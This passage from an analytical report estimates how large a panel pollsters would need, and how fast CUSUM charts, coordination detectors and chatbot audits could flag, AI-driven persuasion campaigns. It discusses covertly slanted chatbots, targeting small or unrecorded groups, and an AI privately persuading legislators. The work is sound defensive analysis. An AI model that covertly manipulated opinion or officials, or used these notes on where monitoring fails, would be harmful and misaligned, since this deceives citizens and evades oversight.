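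CUSUM also does not identify the cause of a drift in opinion. Support for same-sex marriage in the United States rose by an average of 1.6 points a year, and a CUSUM chart set to detect rises would have raised an alarm after about 17 months.

### Three illustrative campaigns

In the three cases below, the estimated shift in opinion is again the share of adults reached, times the effect on each person, times the share of that effect that lasts. The cases are illustrations, not forecasts. The effects come from experiments, but the figures for reach are guesses.

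In the weak case, a fifth of adults use a slanted everyday chatbot, which shifts support among its users by 1 percentage point, as in the basic income experiment by Velez and colleagues. The chatbot is still slanted when the poll is taken, so the effect has not yet faded.

In the middle case, a fifth of adults have one openly persuasive conversation. The effect comes from an experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which participants discussed whether undocumented immigrants should pay the lower university fees charged to state residents. Support for the policy rose by about 13 points immediately and was still about 5 points higher a month later.

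In the strong case, half of adults have a conversation as persuasive as the open one about basic income, which shifted support by 21 points. Forty percent of the effect remains when the survey takes place.

| | Weak | Middling | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of adults reached | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Effect on people reached | 1 point | 13 points | 21 points |
| Share that lasts | 100% | 38% | 40% |
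| National shift | 0.2 points | 1.0 points | 4.2 points |
| American adults who change sides | 0.5 million | 2.6 million | 11 million |
| Panel needed to detect it | 196,000 people | 7,800 people | 440 people |

The panel sizes assume a simple random sample, a ρ of 0.8 and a single topic. A panel weighted as heavily as Pew's was in May would need about twice as many people. With that weighting, a panel of 10,000 would have about a 60 percent chance of detecting the middling campaign. A panel of 1,000 would easily detect the strong campaign if the pollster were watching only the audit law, but two fresh samples of 1,000 would often miss it.

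A pollster could have a better chance of detecting a shift by asking several questions with graded answers instead of one yes-or-no question. In the basic income experiment, three questions on a five-point scale were barely sensitive enough to detect the covert chatbot's effect in a one-sided test. When Velez and colleagues reduced one question to support or no support, the estimated shift was 1 point, with a margin of error of 2.7.

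Reach is the most uncertain part of the calculation. In their comparison of AI with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues note that exposure varies far more between pieces of digital content than persuasiveness does. They add that platforms can limit an AI's access by verifying who is behind an account. The calculation also leaves out what people would otherwise have been doing. If a conversation with a chatbot replaces one with an equally persuasive neighbour, its net effect could be close to zero.

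Chen and colleagues tried to reach people in practice by advertising a chatbot on Meta's platforms, offering $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 users shown the advertisement, 73 wrote at least two messages. They estimated that showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans would win about 57,000 votes, equal to 0.02 percent of adults.

Chatbot persuasion costs an estimated $48 to $74 per vote. At those prices, persuading the 2.3 million people needed for a shift to show up in an ideal panel of 10,000 would cost between $110 million and $170 million, assuming an operator could find enough willing participants. A covert campaign might find people more cheaply by joining their existing conversations, but nobody has measured the cost.

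The timing of the survey matters too. Velez and colleagues estimated a larger effect among people whose chats had recently offered an opening to discuss basic income. The estimate was almost three times the overall figure for people with an opening in the last day before the final survey, and less than twice for those with one in the last week. These groups depended on what people chose to discuss, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits an effect that fades within days. A pollster surveying people a few weeks after a short campaign could find very little of the effect left.

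### Changes that national figures hide

Suppose a campaign targets a religious community that makes up 2 percent of adults and lowers its support for the audit law by 20 points. National support falls by only 0.4 points, which even an ideal panel of 10,000 would probably miss.

That panel would include about 200 members of the community, enough to detect a 6.3-point change among them. A 20-point fall would be obvious if the pollster analyzed their answers separately. A panel of 1,000 would include only about 20, and even a 20-point fall among them would barely be detectable.

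Checking more groups produces more false alarms unless the pollster sets a stricter threshold for each one. With 100 groups of this size in the panel of 10,000, that would raise the minimum detectable change in each from 6.3 to 9.7 points. The pollster can lower the minimum for one group by interviewing more of its members, as Pew Research Center did with non-Hispanic Asian adults in March 2026, but has to guess which group the campaign is targeting. An operator could also target a group that surveys don't usually record, such as readers of a particular forum.

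A campaign could also push people in both directions. Suppose it turned 5 percent of adults against the law and another 5 percent in favour. The average would stay the same, but in a panel of 1,000 the number of people who changed their answer might rise from 100 to about 200. A pollster could notice this by interviewing the same people again, but not by drawing a fresh sample each time.

Elections can be decided by shifts in opinion too small for any survey to detect. Fewer than 3,000 votes separated second and third place in Romania, and detecting a change that small would take a panel of millions. Even changes that look large in election polls can be noise. Pew Research Center gives the example of a Republican candidate whose lead grows from five points in one poll to eight in the next. If each candidate's share has a margin of error of three points, the margin of error for the change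 in the lead is more than eight points.

A campaign can persuade a few officials without moving public opinion at all. If a legislature of 100 supports the audit law by 52 votes to 48, changing three votes is enough to defeat it. An AI that could identify three wavering members would have little reason to spend two years persuading the public. Investigators would have to look for evidence in the officials' messages, meetings and chatbot conversations, most of which are private.

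### When each method could give a warning

A coordination detector can detect a campaign before opinion has changed. In Antonakaki and Ioannidis's Telegram tests, the best detector found campaigns that posted often from two weeks of posts. Monthly surveys of 1,000 people would take 13 months to detect a drift of 0.2 points a month. But the same detector did poorly on campaigns that posted little, and most alarms on a large platform would probably be false.

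An early warning about fake accounts could also help pollsters detect a shift in opinion sooner. The textbook chapter describes starting a CUSUM total at half the limit, 2.5 instead of 0, when there is reason to suspect a problem. For a sudden shift of one standard error, this cuts the average delay from 10.4 surveys to 6.4 and makes false alarms only slightly more common. If a platform found fake accounts attacking the audit law just as the slow drift began, a pollster using this head start would get a signal after about 11 months instead of 13.

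Auditors who asked a chatbot the same questions every day could notice a change in its instructions within a day, long before the change measurably affected opinion.

Asking users about the chatbot itself might work better than asking about their politics. In the basic income experiment, the slant raised users' ratings of the chatbot's bias by 0.12 standard deviations but moved their views by only 0.034 standard deviations. The World Bank's *Back-of-the-envelope power calcs* gives a formula for comparing two groups, which for groups of equal size is the formula above with ρ set to 0. By that formula, a researcher would need about 1,100 users of each version to detect the difference in perceived bias, and about 13,600 of each to detect the difference in views. Outsiders rarely have a comparison group using an unaltered version, but a company that suspected an employee of tampering with its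 chatbot could create one.

The table applies these delays to four hypothetical campaigns. It assumes that pollsters had already been asking the right question every month.

| Campaign | Monthly survey of 1,000 people | Other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts cut support for the audit law by 12 points over two years | Alarm after about 7 months, 17 months before the end | Coordination detectors could find frequent posters within weeks |
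| Fake accounts move an election by 3 points in eight weeks | Probably no alarm before the vote | Coordination detectors could leave a few weeks |
| A chatbot used by a fifth of adults develops a slight slant | Probably never | Daily audits could reveal a sudden change within a day |
| An AI privately persuades three legislators | Never | Chat logs, or a legislator who becomes suspicious |

Monthly surveys could give useful warning of a long persuasion campaign with a large effect on the whole public, provided that investigators could work out the cause in time. They are much too slow for a short election campaign unless the shift is enormous. Romanian polls showed a jump of about ten points in Georgescu's support, but only three or four days before the vote. Coordination detectors might not have caught the campaign much sooner, because the TikTok accounts that promoted him became very active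 just two weeks before election day.
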